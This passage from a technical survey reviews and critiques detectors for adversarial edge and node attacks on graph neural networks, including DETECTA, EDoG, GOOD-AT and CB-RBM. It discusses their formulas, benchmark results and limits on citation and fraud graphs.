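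The deletions show that $v$'s neighbours conflict, but not which edges the attacker added. The right-hand column would be the same if $v$ had been paying $c$ and $d$ for years and $a$ and $b$ were the new neighbours.

### DETECTA: measuring the split among neighbours

DETECTA (Xu and colleagues) scores each node by how strongly its neighbours divide into two groups. It takes the observed graph, the node features and the few known labels, and returns a ranking of nodes.

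If the defender doesn't know the GNN, DETECTA first trains a substitute on the observed graph, the linear model $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW)$ that Nettack also uses. An optional step then narrows the search. For each node, it compares the substitute's output with the output after removing all of the node's edges:

$$d(v) = \max_c \big[\,p_c(v \text{ with its edges}) - p_c(v \text{ without them})\,\big].$$

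Only the nodes with the highest $d(v)$ go on to the next stage. A large value means that a node's neighbours conflict with its own features, which is unusual in a graph with homophily. But $d(v)$ is also large for a node whose features carry little information. Account $v$ has a neutral record, so its $d(v)$ is already 0.39 before the attack, and it falls to 0.29 after the payments to $c$ and $d$, when it should rise. If the account's record had contained two suspicious signs and no ordinary ones, the holder would have needed four such payments to flip the label, and $d(v)$ would have risen from under 0.01 to 0.60. DETECTA skips this filtering step by default, although keeping only the top 60% of nodes improved detection on Citeseer under Nettack.

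The next step works out what each neighbour would vote for without the smoothing. Let $Z = XW$, so that row $u$ of $Z$ depends only on node $u$'s own features. For a neighbour $u$ with predicted class $c$, DETECTA calculates how much each of $u$'s own neighbours $w$ contributes to that prediction:

$$e(u,w) = \hat{A}_{uu}\hat{A}_{uw}Z_{wc} + \hat{A}_{uw}(\hat{A}Z)_{wc}.$$

The first term covers features that pass from $w$ to $u$ in the first round of aggregation and stay there in the second. The second term covers what $w$ collects in the first round and passes on in the second. After normalisation, these contributions become the probabilities of a random walk, which therefore tends to move from $u$ to nodes that support its label. If the walk visits $w_1, \dots, w_l$, the updated vector for $u$ is

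$$R_v[u] = s_u + \sum_{i=1}^{l} \eta^i s_{w_i},$$

where $s_u$ is the softmax of row $u$ of $Z$ and $\eta$ discounts distant nodes. The default is the average of ten walks of three steps with $\eta = 0.8$, which leaves about a third of the weight on $u$'s own features. The rest comes from nodes around it, so one oddly worded paper in an otherwise uniform community no longer looks like a dissenter.

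The score itself is the variance of these vectors along their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most:

$$s(v) = \lambda_1\big(\mathrm{cov}(R_v)\big),$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. For simplicity, take the four neighbours from the earlier example, two with (0.9, 0.1) and two with (0.1, 0.9), and leave out the walks. The variance along the line joining the two camps is 0.32. With two classes there is no other direction, so the choice of component matters only when there are more. Suppose a paper's neighbours have a total variance of 0.12. If it comes from small differences spread evenly over six directions, the score is 0.02. If it comes from a split into two camps, the score is 0.12. Attacks produce the second pattern because they push towards one target label.

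An ablation on Citeseer tests the two ideas separately. Replacing the walks with ordinary aggregation lowered the AUROC against Nettack from 0.89 to 0.81. Using the updated vectors in the older KL score raised its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.83 against Nettack and from 0.59 to 0.80 against Mettack. Much of the gain therefore comes from undoing the smoothing. However, the updated vectors lowered the Jensen–Shannon test's AUROC against Mettack from 0.70 to 0.59.

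### The similarity variant and its results

A second version of DETECTA computes the similarity of each pair of neighbours, $\exp(-\kappa\|R_v[i]-R_v[j]\|^2)$, and uses the largest eigenvalue (in magnitude) of the resulting matrix as the score. Awkwardly, this score falls when the neighbours disagree. If all $k$ neighbours are identical, every entry is 1 and the largest eigenvalue is $k$. Any disagreement reduces some entries, and therefore the eigenvalue.

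With the published settings, disagreement has little effect on the score. The vectors can't be far enough apart for any similarity to drop below 0.84, so the score always lies within 16% of the node's number of neighbours. As printed, the formula mostly counts neighbours. That would work quite well against an attack that can double their number, and Xu and colleagues remark that this version does better on victims with many neighbours. Their code may compute something else. The experiments don't include a baseline that ranks nodes by number of neighbours, which would show whether the score is doing more than counting them.

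Xu and colleagues tested both versions on four citation networks with a GCN. Each targeted attack had 40 victims, with a budget for each victim equal to its number of neighbours. Each global attack could change 5% of all edges. The table shows the range of AUROC across the four networks.

| Attack | DETECTA, feature version | DETECTA, similarity version |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack, direct | 0.88–0.94 | 0.90–0.94 |
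| FGA | 0.88–0.92 | 0.91–0.95 |
| IG-JSMA | 0.78–0.85 | 0.77–0.86 |
| DICE | 0.73–0.81 | 0.75–0.83 |
| Mettack | 0.75–0.94 | 0.70–0.83 |
| Nettack, indirect | 0.58–0.71 | 0.65–0.72 |

Both versions average 0.848 when the indirect attack is left out, compared with 0.786 for the best competing method, the 2021 single-node test. General anomaly detectors that don't take GNNs into account averaged about 0.62. The improvement is large for Mettack on Cora-ML (0.94 for the feature version against 0.76 for the 2021 test) but small for IG-JSMA, and one of the general anomaly detectors did best against IG-JSMA on Pubmed. The feature version is better evidence that measuring the split works, because it reaches the same average without the problem of counting neighbours.

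Against indirect Nettack, the similarity version ranges from 0.651 on Pubmed, where the 2021 test did slightly better, to 0.721 on Citeseer. The feature version is below 0.6 on three of the four networks. An indirect attack may leave no second group of nodes around the victim. The walks can reach the altered edges but evidently recover little of the signal. If the similarity version does count neighbours, even its modest lead here may only reflect which nodes were chosen as victims.

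All these results are for poisoning attacks, where the attacker's edges could already have distorted $W$ and therefore every neighbour's vote. The votes should be more reliable under evasion. Xu and colleagues say that a defender who knows the GNN can skip training the substitute. This needs some adapting for a GCN, which has two weight matrices separated by a ReLU rather than a single $W$. One option is to get each node's own vote by running the trained model on the graph with its edges removed.

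With fixed weights, the attacker's edge changes also no longer need to survive retraining, so the attacker can optimise them against one known model. Jin and colleagues classify Nettack and FGA as usable before or after training, IG-JSMA as an evasion attack and Mettack as poisoning only. The Mettack row is therefore the least relevant to a deployed model with fixed weights. Xu and colleagues ran no test in that setting, so it is unclear how far the results in the other rows apply to it.

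### Similarity across an edge

DETECTA flags a victim node but doesn't identify which of its edges to remove. The simplest edge detector, which needs neither labels nor a model, treats an edge as suspicious when the two nodes it connects have low Jaccard similarity. For nodes with binary features, such as whether each word appears in a paper, this is the number of features both nodes have divided by the number at least one has. Two papers with 20 listed words each, four of them in common, have a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11.

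Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed this score after examining which edges attacks change. In one case on Cora-ML, Nettack attacked a node with three neighbours. It deleted the edge to a neighbour with a similarity of 0.113 and added edges to two nodes that shared no features with the target. Very different neighbours shift the GCN's weighted average the most, and an edge affects every feature at once, so the attacks tended to change edges rather than single features.

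The deleted edge counted as a link between similar nodes, although their similarity was only 0.113. Genuine edges can therefore have a similarity close to zero, and a threshold much above zero would flag many of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues removed only edges with a similarity of exactly zero and then retrained the GCN. Its accuracy on the clean graph barely changed (80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML, 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer). Among 40 nodes attacked with Nettack, accuracy rose from 2.5% to 60% on Cora-ML and to 77.5% on Citeseer.

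These figures measure repair, so they are of little use for judging how many attack edges the score finds or how many original edges it removes. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured detection in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, testing twelve edge scores against five attacks on the whole graph. Cosine similarity, which is closely related to Jaccard, separated added from original edges with an AUROC of 0.79–0.90 on three citation networks.

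Xu and colleagues flagged victim nodes by averaging the Jaccard similarity over each node's edges. The AUROC was 0.73–0.79 against direct Nettack, but only 0.54–0.59 against DICE and 0.49 against Mettack on Cora. Jo and colleagues scored Cora's edges individually and got 0.81 against DICE and 0.84 against Mettack. The experiments differ in budget and other details, but averaging probably explains much of the gap. One edge with zero similarity among ten lowers the average only from 0.11 to 0.10, well within the ordinary variation between Cora's papers. Taking the lowest similarity instead would preserve the signal but would flag well-connected unperturbed nodes more often, because each extra edge is another chance of a low value. DICE also deletes edges, and a node that has only lost an edge has no suspicious edge to detect.

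### EDoG: how plausible is each edge?

Shared features are only one reason to expect an edge. In *EDoG*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), a separate group from the one behind DETECTA, instead train models to predict which edges the graph should contain. They assume an evasion attacker who has full knowledge of the GNN and only adds edges. The defender has the observed graph, its features and a few labels, and the method gives each edge a suspicion score.

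EDoG combines three detectors. One is a link predictor that uses logistic regression on five standard quantities for a pair of nodes, including their distance and number of common neighbours, and a sixth learned from GCN embeddings. It learns to distinguish existing edges from an equal number of unconnected pairs. An existing edge is suspicious if its predicted probability is low.

The second detector is a graph generator, a GCN that rebuilds small subgraphs by adding one edge at a time. At each step, it gives each unconnected pair of nodes a probability of being the next edge. The lower an edge's average probability across the steps, the higher its suspicion score. The subgraphs are the two-step neighbourhoods of individual nodes, so if an attack adds only a few edges, most subgraphs will contain none of them. To further reduce contamination of the training data, one version of the generator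 trains only after removing the half of the edges that the link predictor scores as least plausible.

Xu, Yu and colleagues report that over 99% of the subgraphs contain no added edge when the attacker adds one edge, and that over 90% contain none under the larger attacks. The second figure is surprising for Mettack, which can increase the number of edges by 5%. If the added edges were scattered at random, a subgraph with only ten edges would have a nearly 40% chance of containing at least one. The 90% figure could hold for Mettack only if its added edges cluster heavily.

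Both detectors have trouble when the attacker adds many edges to one node. A single link from a paper on topic 1 to a paper on topic 2 looks odd, but three such links make each other more plausible because together they suggest that the first paper is related to topic 2. The third detector, a one-class support vector machine, therefore looks for edges whose endpoints have unusual neighbourhoods. It uses the number of predicted classes among each endpoint's neighbours, how often the most common classes occur, and the endpoint's betweenness, which is high for a node that lies on many shortest paths. EDoG averages all three detectors when the endpoints have more than six neighbours in total, and leaves out the third detector otherwise.

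The AUROCs below are for direct attacks on Cora with several added edges. Each row rests on only five victims.

| Victim's neighbours | Link prediction | Graph generation | Outlier detection | EDoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| 6–10 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 11–15 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 16 or more | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

For the victim nodes with the most neighbours, the link predictor rates an added edge as more plausible than an original one about two times in three. The outlier detector works on these nodes but fails on those with few neighbours. EDoG averages the scores of its components, which avoids the worst failures but can lower performance considerably. It scores 0.62 in a case where one component alone scores 0.91. A defender who doesn't know the attack can still count a node's neighbours, so giving the outlier detector more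 weight for well-connected nodes seems an obvious improvement.

According to its abstract, EDoG achieves an AUROC above 0.8 without knowledge of the attack. Averaged over Cora, Citeseer and a private graph of transaction rules, its AUROC is 0.86 for a single added edge, 0.76 for direct attacks with several edges, 0.83 for indirect attacks and 0.73 for Mettack. The private graph raises these averages. Against Mettack, EDoG scored 0.97 on that graph, 0.69 on Cora and 0.52 on Citeseer, which is close to chance. The Katz index, an old measure that counts the walks between two nodes and gives shorter ones more weight, scored 0.85 against a single edge. EDoG's clearest advantage is on direct attacks with several edges, where it averaged 0.76 and Katz averaged 0.62.

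EDoG handles indirect attacks better than DETECTA because it scores edges, and the edges that an indirect attack adds are still in the graph. The defender learns which edges to investigate, but not which node's label the attacker wanted to change.

### Newer edge scores

LEO, the learned edge scorer by Jo and colleagues, extends link prediction. It combines the outputs of a GNN on the observed graph, a GNN on a second graph inferred from the data, and a similarity measure such as cosine, weighting them differently for each pair of nodes. LEO trains on existing edges as genuine examples and random unconnected pairs as false ones. Because the attacker may have added some of the existing edges, LEO drops the least plausible ones from its training set each round. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of graph and attack, with 0.86–0.97 on the citation networks. All five attacks were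 global and changed 10% of the edges, so the result doesn't show that LEO would detect four edges added around one victim.

Edge removal has also returned in a more elaborate form. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, start from a matrix $H$ that records how similar each pair of nodes is after one round of aggregation. They cluster the nodes to get provisional labels $\hat{y}$ and calculate

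$$\mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2\,\hat{y}^{\top}H^{-1}\hat{y}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes. Roughly, the value is low when similar nodes share a provisional label. With true labels in place of $\hat{y}$, the same quantity appears in an upper bound on the error of a simple GNN. An edge's score is the absolute change in GKC when that edge is removed.

The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so an edge that helps the classifier can score as high as one that harms it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that high-scoring edges in a clean graph need not be harmful. Their evidence for the score is the classifier's accuracy after pruning. On Cora, with a Mettack budget of 25% of the edges, pruning by the score raised GCN accuracy from 53% to 83%, while removing edges between nodes with low Jaccard similarity raised it to 75%.

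That is a strong result for a defence but weak evidence about detection. The search over pruning rates starts at 10%, so even on clean Cora the method removes at least a tenth of the edges, all of them false alarms. Accuracy there was 84.0%, compared with 83.7% without pruning. A GCN can evidently lose many genuine edges without much harm, but that many false alarms would matter to an investigator who had to follow up each one.

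*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) repeatedly drops a random share of the edges and measures how much each node's prediction varies. It targets backdoors, in which an attacker trains the model to respond to a planted pattern called a trigger. A prediction that depends on a trigger changes sharply when the trigger's edge is dropped, while dropping ordinary neighbours at the same rate leaves their average influence roughly unchanged. Evasion attacks that rely on one decisive edge should cause similar variation. An attacker who can add more edges than are needed to flip the label can reduce this variation, because losing one or two edges then no longer changes the label.

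### Honest bridges and low homophily

If an unattacked paper cites two fields equally, DETECTA, like prox2, gives it the same score as an attacked node with the same neighbours. EDoG's outlier detector will flag such papers too, partly because a node that joins two communities tends to have high betweenness. The equivalent in a payment network is a wholesaler or currency exchange that deals with otherwise separate groups of customers.

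Edge scores produce false positives in slightly different cases. A link predictor rates the first legitimate link between two communities as implausible because the two nodes have no common neighbours. In citation graphs, Jaccard similarity wrongly flags papers with short word lists and papers that cite a method from another field.

One experiment with EDoG gives a rough idea of how edge detectors score unusual but harmless edges. Xu, Yu and colleagues added up to 16 random edges to Cora and Citeseer and checked whether the detector mistook them for an attack. On their scale, 50% means that the detector scores random and existing edges alike, and lower values mean that it scores the random ones as more suspicious. EDoG averaged 31% over the ten tests, against 8% for the Katz index. EDoG is therefore less prone to mistaking random edges for an attack, but its average is still below 50%, so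 the claim that it ignores most random edges is too strong.

In graphs with low homophily, these exceptions are normal. The optional score $d(v)$ is high for most nodes with informative features, because their neighbours routinely differ from them. DETECTA's variance is high wherever unperturbed neighbourhoods are mixed, and its walks don't help if a neighbour's own neighbours have different labels from that neighbour. All four of its test graphs are citation networks, so Xu and colleagues did not measure how quickly performance declines as homophily falls. EDoG's outlier detector would learn to treat mixed neighbourhoods as normal and no longer flag them.

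Jo and colleagues tested edge scores on two networks of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel, with homophily of 0.24 and 0.21, compared with 0.74–0.81 for the citation networks. On the Wikipedia networks, the AUROC of cosine similarity fell to 0.45–0.59, about chance. LEO still scored 0.88–0.98, and a simple low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix scored 0.91–0.97. These two methods learn which nodes usually connect, so they don't need connected nodes to be alike.

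These graphs differ in density as well as homophily. A node has about 20 neighbours on average in Chameleon and 42 in Squirrel, compared with three to five in the citation networks, and a dense graph gives a link predictor far more to learn from. A sparse payment network with low homophily would be a harder test. Learned patterns can also fail badly when the attack changes. On a social network of music listeners, a model that used only the number of neighbours of each endpoint had an AUROC of 0.81 against DICE but 0.25 against a gradient-based attack, where it usually rated the attacker's edges as more genuine than the real ones.

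## Detectors trained on clean or simulated data

A detector can learn its score from examples of attacks or from clean data alone. If it learns from examples, it may miss attacks that look different from them. A detector trained on clean data learns only what is normal, so it can flag attacks that nobody has simulated, but it will also flag legitimate nodes that happen to be unusual.

### A random forest on graph statistics

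*DeepInsight* describes each node by 17 numbers computed only from the graph's edges. Six describe the node itself, including its number of neighbours, its betweenness and its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are joined by an edge). The other eleven describe the subgraph within two steps of the node, including its size, its density and its share of leaf nodes (nodes with one neighbour). A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, is trained on these numbers to separate attacked nodes from unattacked ones. At test time, the detector computes the same numbers from the observed graph and uses the forest to classify the nodes. It does not use the GNN or the node features.

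The training examples came from Nettack, Mettack and GradArgmax, a gradient-based attack that in these experiments could delete only two edges. Across three citation networks and Polblogs, the forest's accuracy was 0.82–0.91 for Nettack, 0.92–0.97 for Mettack and 0.97–0.98 for GradArgmax, though the Mettack results exclude Pubmed. The forest was almost as accurate with the four most informative numbers as with all 17. Nettack and Mettack tend to link the victim to nodes with few neighbours, which gives the victim more neighbours and higher betweenness.

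The AUROCs in the paper are nearly identical to the accuracies. On Cora, both are 0.825 for Nettack. This would happen if the AUROCs were calculated from the forest's yes-or-no predictions instead of a ranking, on equal numbers of attacked and unattacked nodes. In that case, they wouldn't be comparable with other detectors' AUROCs. The accuracy and the precision (the share of flagged nodes that were attacked, here 0.811) would then mean the forest flagged about 85% of the attacked nodes and 20% of the unattacked ones. Zhang, Khan and Coates got about as good a result on Cora with prox1 and prox2, which need no examples of attacks.

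The GradArgmax result is less impressive than it looks. The experiments kept only attacks that fooled the classifier, and on the citation networks most of the nodes in those attacks had no edges left, so a rule that flags isolated nodes would catch those nodes.

*NeuroTrace* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, distinguishes three ways to test a detector: train and test on the same attack, train on a mixture and test on each attack in it, or train on one kind of attack and test on another. Only the last shows whether the detector transfers to unseen attacks. *DeepInsight* has no such test, and some of its results suggest that transfer would be poor. A forest can identify which of the three attacks produced a node with an AUROC of 0.92 or more, so the attacks leave different traces. Transfer between Nettack and Mettack seems plausible because both raise the same metrics. GradArgmax lowers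 them, so a forest that has learned to flag high betweenness could rate GradArgmax's targets as safer than ordinary nodes.

### Training on simulated attack edges

Adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, trains the model on attacked inputs while keeping the original labels. *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a problem for graphs because the limit on an attack's changes usually applies to the whole graph, so an attack can replace most of the edges of a node with few neighbours. The node's original label may then be wrong, in which case training teaches the model to predict the wrong class.

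Their method, GOOD-AT, uses the simulated attacks to train a detector for added edges instead. (The similarly named *GOODAT* (2024) is a different method, which decides whether a whole graph is out of distribution.) The defender trains a GCN on the clean graph and fixes its weights. They then attack the graph with projected gradient descent (PGD), which treats each possible edge change as a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers to do the most damage within the budget, and uses them as probabilities to sample the changes. For an edge between $u$ and $v$, the detector's input is

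$$e_{uv} = \big[\,f(A',X)_u,\; f(A',X)_v,\; x_u,\; x_v\,\big],$$

where $f(A',X)$ is the GCN's output on the attacked graph and $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the features of the two nodes. The features are there because an attack can make the outputs unreliable. A small neural network learns to separate the attack's edges from the original ones. By contrast, Jo and colleagues trained LEO without simulated attacks. Since PGD samples its edges, each run gives a different attacked graph, and the defender trains one detector on each of up to 20 graphs.

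At test time, every detector examines every edge in the observed graph. GOOD-AT removes an edge if any detector flags it, then runs the fixed GCN on what remains. It can't restore edges that an attacker has deleted. Removing an edge when only one detector flags it also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of the original edges, and their mistakes were independent, together they would remove about 18% of those edges. The mistakes are surely correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but Li and colleagues report only the classifier's accuracy, not detection error rates.

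On Cora, a PGD attack that changed 15% of the edges left a GCN with 66.4% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for GOOD-AT. Another table in the paper lists GOOD-AT's accuracy as only 76.8%, even with 20 detectors, under what appears to be the same attack and budget. Both figures come from a setting that favours the defender, who has the clean graph, including the test nodes, and so has little need for a detector.

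A more useful experiment hid the test nodes and their edges during training. With a PGD budget of 10%, accuracy was as follows.

| | GCN | Jaccard edge removal | GOOD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59.3% | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| Citeseer | 49.8% | 59.8% | 69.2% |

GOOD-AT therefore doesn't need to have seen the clean edges of the nodes it protects. It isn't limited to protecting GCNs either, since detectors trained with a GCN still protected GAT and two other GNN designs.

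Li and colleagues also tested two other gradient-based attacks, PR-BCD and GR-BCD, which were absent from training. On Cora at the 15% budget, accuracy was 82.0% against PR-BCD and 83.2% against GR-BCD, slightly higher than against PGD. The experiment had no undefended GCN for comparison, so these attacks may simply have been weaker than PGD.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) provides perturbed graphs that give better evidence. They come from attacks on several other defences, each attack designed for the defence it targeted. On these graphs, Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy stayed above that of a model that ignores edges, averaged over budgets. A GCN that lost no accuracy would score 0.61 on Cora and 0.22 on Citeseer. Under evasion, GOOD-AT scored 0.54–0.58 on Cora across the sets of attacks, and the undefended GCN scored 0.32–0.58. On Citeseer, GOOD-AT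 scored 0.10–0.18 and the undefended GCN scored 0.03–0.17.

So GOOD-AT does transfer, at least among attacks of this type. Li and colleagues suggest that different attacks choose similar edges because the number of possible edge changes is limited. That may be true of attacks that follow gradients to lower accuracy across the whole graph, as nearly all of these do. Nettack changes a few edges around one victim node, and those edges could look quite different, but GOOD-AT has not been tested against it. None of these attackers had access to GOOD-AT's detectors either, and its accuracy falls further when attackers do. For EDoG, Xu, Yu and colleagues report that the AUROC rises from about 0.8 to over 0.85 when the defender knows the attack.

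### Learning what normal neighbours look like

A detector can use clean data by fitting a probability density to a model's internal representations of unattacked inputs, then flagging inputs whose density is unusual. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) applies this method to models pre-trained for use on many graphs, and reports an AUROC of about 0.87 for one of them, GFT. The test is two-sided, flagging densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low, because an attack can make a node look more normal, as happened with the energy of account $v$ in the payment example.

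In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy describe CB-RBM, a detector that looks for injected accounts whose features don't fit those of their neighbours. It doesn't use a GNN, so an alarm doesn't mean that any prediction has changed.

The method relies on the fact that accounts which interact tend to have related features. An attacker chooses the new account's features and edges but can't change the features of existing accounts. CB-RBM summarises the neighbours of node $i$ in a context vector,

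$$c_i = s \odot \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} x_j,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of $s$ is 1 or −1, and is −1 for features on which neighbours tend to be opposites. If wallets that send many payments mostly deal with wallets that send few, for example, the detector flips that feature so that a normal wallet still matches its context. It learns $s$ from the features alone. This helps on the Ethereum graph, where scores such as prox1 can fail.

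The model is a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a neural network with one layer of hidden on-off units that assigns low free energy to inputs like its training data. For features $v$ and context $c$, the free energy is

$$F(v,c) = \tfrac12\|v-b_v\|^2 - \sum_{j=1}^{n_h}\mathrm{softplus}(a_j+\hat c_j), \qquad a_j = w_j^\top v+b_j,$$

where $n_h$ is the number of hidden units, $\mathrm{softplus}(x)=\log(1+e^x)$, and $b_v$, $b_j$ and $w_j$ are learned. The context reaches unit $j$ through $\hat c_j = (U_j^\top c)\,\sigma(g_j^\top c)$. Here $U_j$ and $g_j$ are learned vectors, and the logistic function $\sigma$ acts as a gate between 0 and 1 that can shut out uninformative context.

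The Context Boost (CB) is the drop in free energy when the model receives the context as well as the features:

$$\mathrm{CB}(v,c) = F(v,0)-F(v,c) = \sum_{j=1}^{n_h}\big[\mathrm{softplus}(a_j+\hat c_j)-\mathrm{softplus}(a_j)\big].$$

Suppose the features give a hidden unit $a_j = 1$. A context with $\hat c_j = 3$ then adds 2.70 to CB, and one with $\hat c_j = 0.1$ adds only 0.07. If the features don't activate the unit, as when $a_j = -3$, the context with $\hat c_j = 3$ adds only 0.64. CB is therefore high when features and context activate the same units. On the Ethereum graph, a typical legitimate wallet had a CB of 1,046 and an injected one had 28.

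CB-RBM uses one-class training, so it learns only from accounts assumed to be legitimate and needs no examples of fraud. Training lowers the free energy of these accounts' real features and contexts relative to inputs that the model generates. The detection score is $-\mathrm{CB}$, and the threshold is its 95th percentile on held-out accounts from the same pool, for a target FPR of 5%. In practice, the pool would consist of accounts with no abuse report after a waiting period. The experiments instead use the datasets' benign labels to define the pool, which makes it cleaner than most operators would have.

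### What the separation theorem proves

The theorem says that legitimate accounts have a higher average CB than injected ones. It makes five assumptions:

1. The average cosine similarity between a legitimate node's features and its context is at least $\rho_0 > 0$.
2. For some fraction of the hidden units, features and context both give non-negative input with at least some fixed probability.
3. The mean squared lengths of the feature and context vectors are at most $M_x^2$ and $M_c^2$.
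4. The attacker's context activates each unit only weakly: the average of $\max(\hat c_j, 0)$ is at most $\rho_1\|U_j\|M_c$, with $\rho_1<\rho_0$.
5. On legitimate nodes, the gains from the units in assumption 2 exceed the losses from all units by at least $\gamma$ per hidden unit.

Assumption 5 implies that the average CB of legitimate nodes, $\Psi$, is at least $n_h\gamma$. Each unit adds at most $\max(\hat c_j,0)$ to CB, so assumption 4 implies that the average for injected nodes, $\Phi$, is at most $n_h\rho_1\bar uM_c$, where $\bar u$ is the average length of the vectors $U_j$. If $\rho_1\bar uM_c\le\gamma-\varepsilon$, then $\Psi-\Phi\ge n_h\varepsilon$.

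Assumptions 4 and 5 already contain most of the conclusion. A defender can check assumption 5 on clean data, but assumption 4 is a claim about what attackers will do. Bayram and Cordy report that assumption 5 holds for both of their main models, but they don't give the values of $\gamma$ and $\rho_1$ needed to tell whether the theorem's condition is met.

A gap between averages also doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. For that, the paper uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its average. With the threshold halfway between $\Psi$ and $\Phi$,

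$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \frac{4\,\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{CB}\mid\text{legitimate}]}{(\Psi-\Phi)^2}.$$

The proof shows only that the variance is at most $S^2$, where $S=n_h\bar uM_c$. This upper bound is 8,300 times the measured variance on Ethereum and 237,000 times on Reddit. An error-rate bound above 1 is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%.

Bayram and Cordy acknowledge that their bounds can be vacuous, and they always are when computed from only the guaranteed quantities. The argument that limits the variance also limits $\Psi$ to at most $S$, so the gap that the theorem certifies can't exceed $S$. The guaranteed bound on the FPR is then at least $4S^2/S^2=4$, or 400%. Adding hidden units doesn't help because the numerator and denominator both grow with $n_h^2$. Using the measured variance could give a useful number, but it would only be an estimate, so the case for CB-RBM rests on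 its experiments.

### Results on simulated and real adversaries

Bayram and Cordy simulated four attacks. In isolated injection, a new account has fraudulent features and random noise as its context. Feature camouflage uses the same noise but copies the account's features from the legitimate distribution. In the Sybil attack, a fraudulent account links to 50 interconnected decoys with nearly legitimate features. In relation camouflage, the fraudulent account links to the ten legitimate accounts with the most neighbours.

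The table gives AUROCs on four graphs: Ethereum wallets, Reddit users, crowd workers (Tolokers) and Yelp reviews (YelpChi). The last row is the average feature–context similarity $\rho_0$.

| | Ethereum | Reddit | Tolokers | YelpChi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated injection | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.766 |
| Feature camouflage | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Sybil | above 0.99 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.749 |
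| Relation camouflage | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| $\rho_0$ | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

On Ethereum and Reddit, the two main datasets, the AUROC is at least 0.96 for every attack. At the calibrated 5% FPR, the lowest TPR is 88.2%, for relation camouflage on Reddit.

Detectors trained on real fraud did well only where there were enough examples. XGBGraph, a tree-based detector, was trained on 932 phishing wallets for Ethereum and had AUROCs of 0.989–0.999, about as good as CB-RBM. On Reddit, where it was trained on 166 banned users, its AUROCs were only 0.59–0.64.

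The first two attacks are probably too easy to detect. Their context is independent noise in every feature, but a real account's context is an average of existing accounts, whose features are usually correlated. On Reddit, the untrained cosine similarity between features and context had an AUROC of 1.00 on both attacks. Linking to the ten biggest hubs may also be poor camouflage because an ordinary wallet's neighbours don't look like ten hubs.

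Another experiment supports this concern. Its score is the TPR multiplied by the share of legitimate nodes that the detector doesn't flag after drift. On Ethereum, the score was 0.94 for fraudulent features with random context, but 0.11 for the same features with legitimate context. CB-RBM evidently detects missing context there and relies little on the features. An attacker who can obtain a normal-looking context can therefore evade it, and one with access to the detector's gradients can do even more damage.

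Real adversaries have had time to build up such a context. When Bayram and Cordy scored the actual phishing wallets and banned users with their existing neighbours, the AUROC was 0.84 on Ethereum and 0.54 on Reddit, barely above chance. CB-RBM is therefore suited to detecting adversaries who are new to the network. Honest newcomers also lack context, so Bayram and Cordy recommend using the score to rank cases for human review, not to block accounts automatically.

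The detector fails most clearly on YelpChi, where its TPR was 15–42% on the first three attacks. GraphSAGE, a GNN trained on labelled fraud, did far better on all three. Bayram and Cordy point out that groups of fraudulent reviews on Yelp have a slightly more coherent context than legitimate reviews (0.306 compared with 0.293). That can't be the whole explanation, because isolated injection and feature camouflage replace the fraudsters' context with noise. A low $\rho_0$ doesn't explain the failure either, since Ethereum has almost the same value and Tolokers a lower one. An operator who measured only $\rho_0$ on a new graph could not predict whether the detector would work.

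### Drift and a contaminated training pool

To simulate drift, Bayram and Cordy shifted the node features slightly at each of 20 steps and recomputed the contexts, keeping the model and threshold fixed. The false positive rate rose from 5% to 6.1% on Ethereum and 7.1% on Reddit. In a separate run, the rates were 5.2% and 8.4%. With a standard RBM, which doesn't use neighbour context, the rates reached 99.8% and 89.4%.

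CB differs from the standard RBM in both its use of context and its use of subtraction. The standard RBM's score is the free energy, which includes the term $\frac12\|v-b_v\|^2$. This term grows as features move away from their old values, but the subtraction in CB cancels it. Context alone doesn't provide stability, because a neural network that predicted a node's features from its context and flagged large errors had a 95.7% false positive rate on Reddit after the same drift. CB's stability therefore seems to come mainly from the subtraction.

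A second theorem bounds how far the average CB can move under smooth drift, but this bound is also very loose. On Ethereum, the bound after 20 steps is about 29,000, while the observed shift was 55. The formula for how long the average legitimate score is guaranteed to stay on the correct side of the threshold gives 0.32 steps.

Changes to the edges caused more false alarms than changes to the features. When the experiment also added 10% more edges, mostly closing triangles as growing networks do, the FPR was about 13% on both graphs. With 50% more edges, it was 37% on Ethereum and 35% on Reddit. Recomputing the threshold from current accounts brought the FPR back to 5% and required no fraud labels. On real Ethereum data, with everything fixed on data up to 2017, the FPR instead fell to 3.1% by the end of 2018, and CB-RBM still caught every isolated injection.

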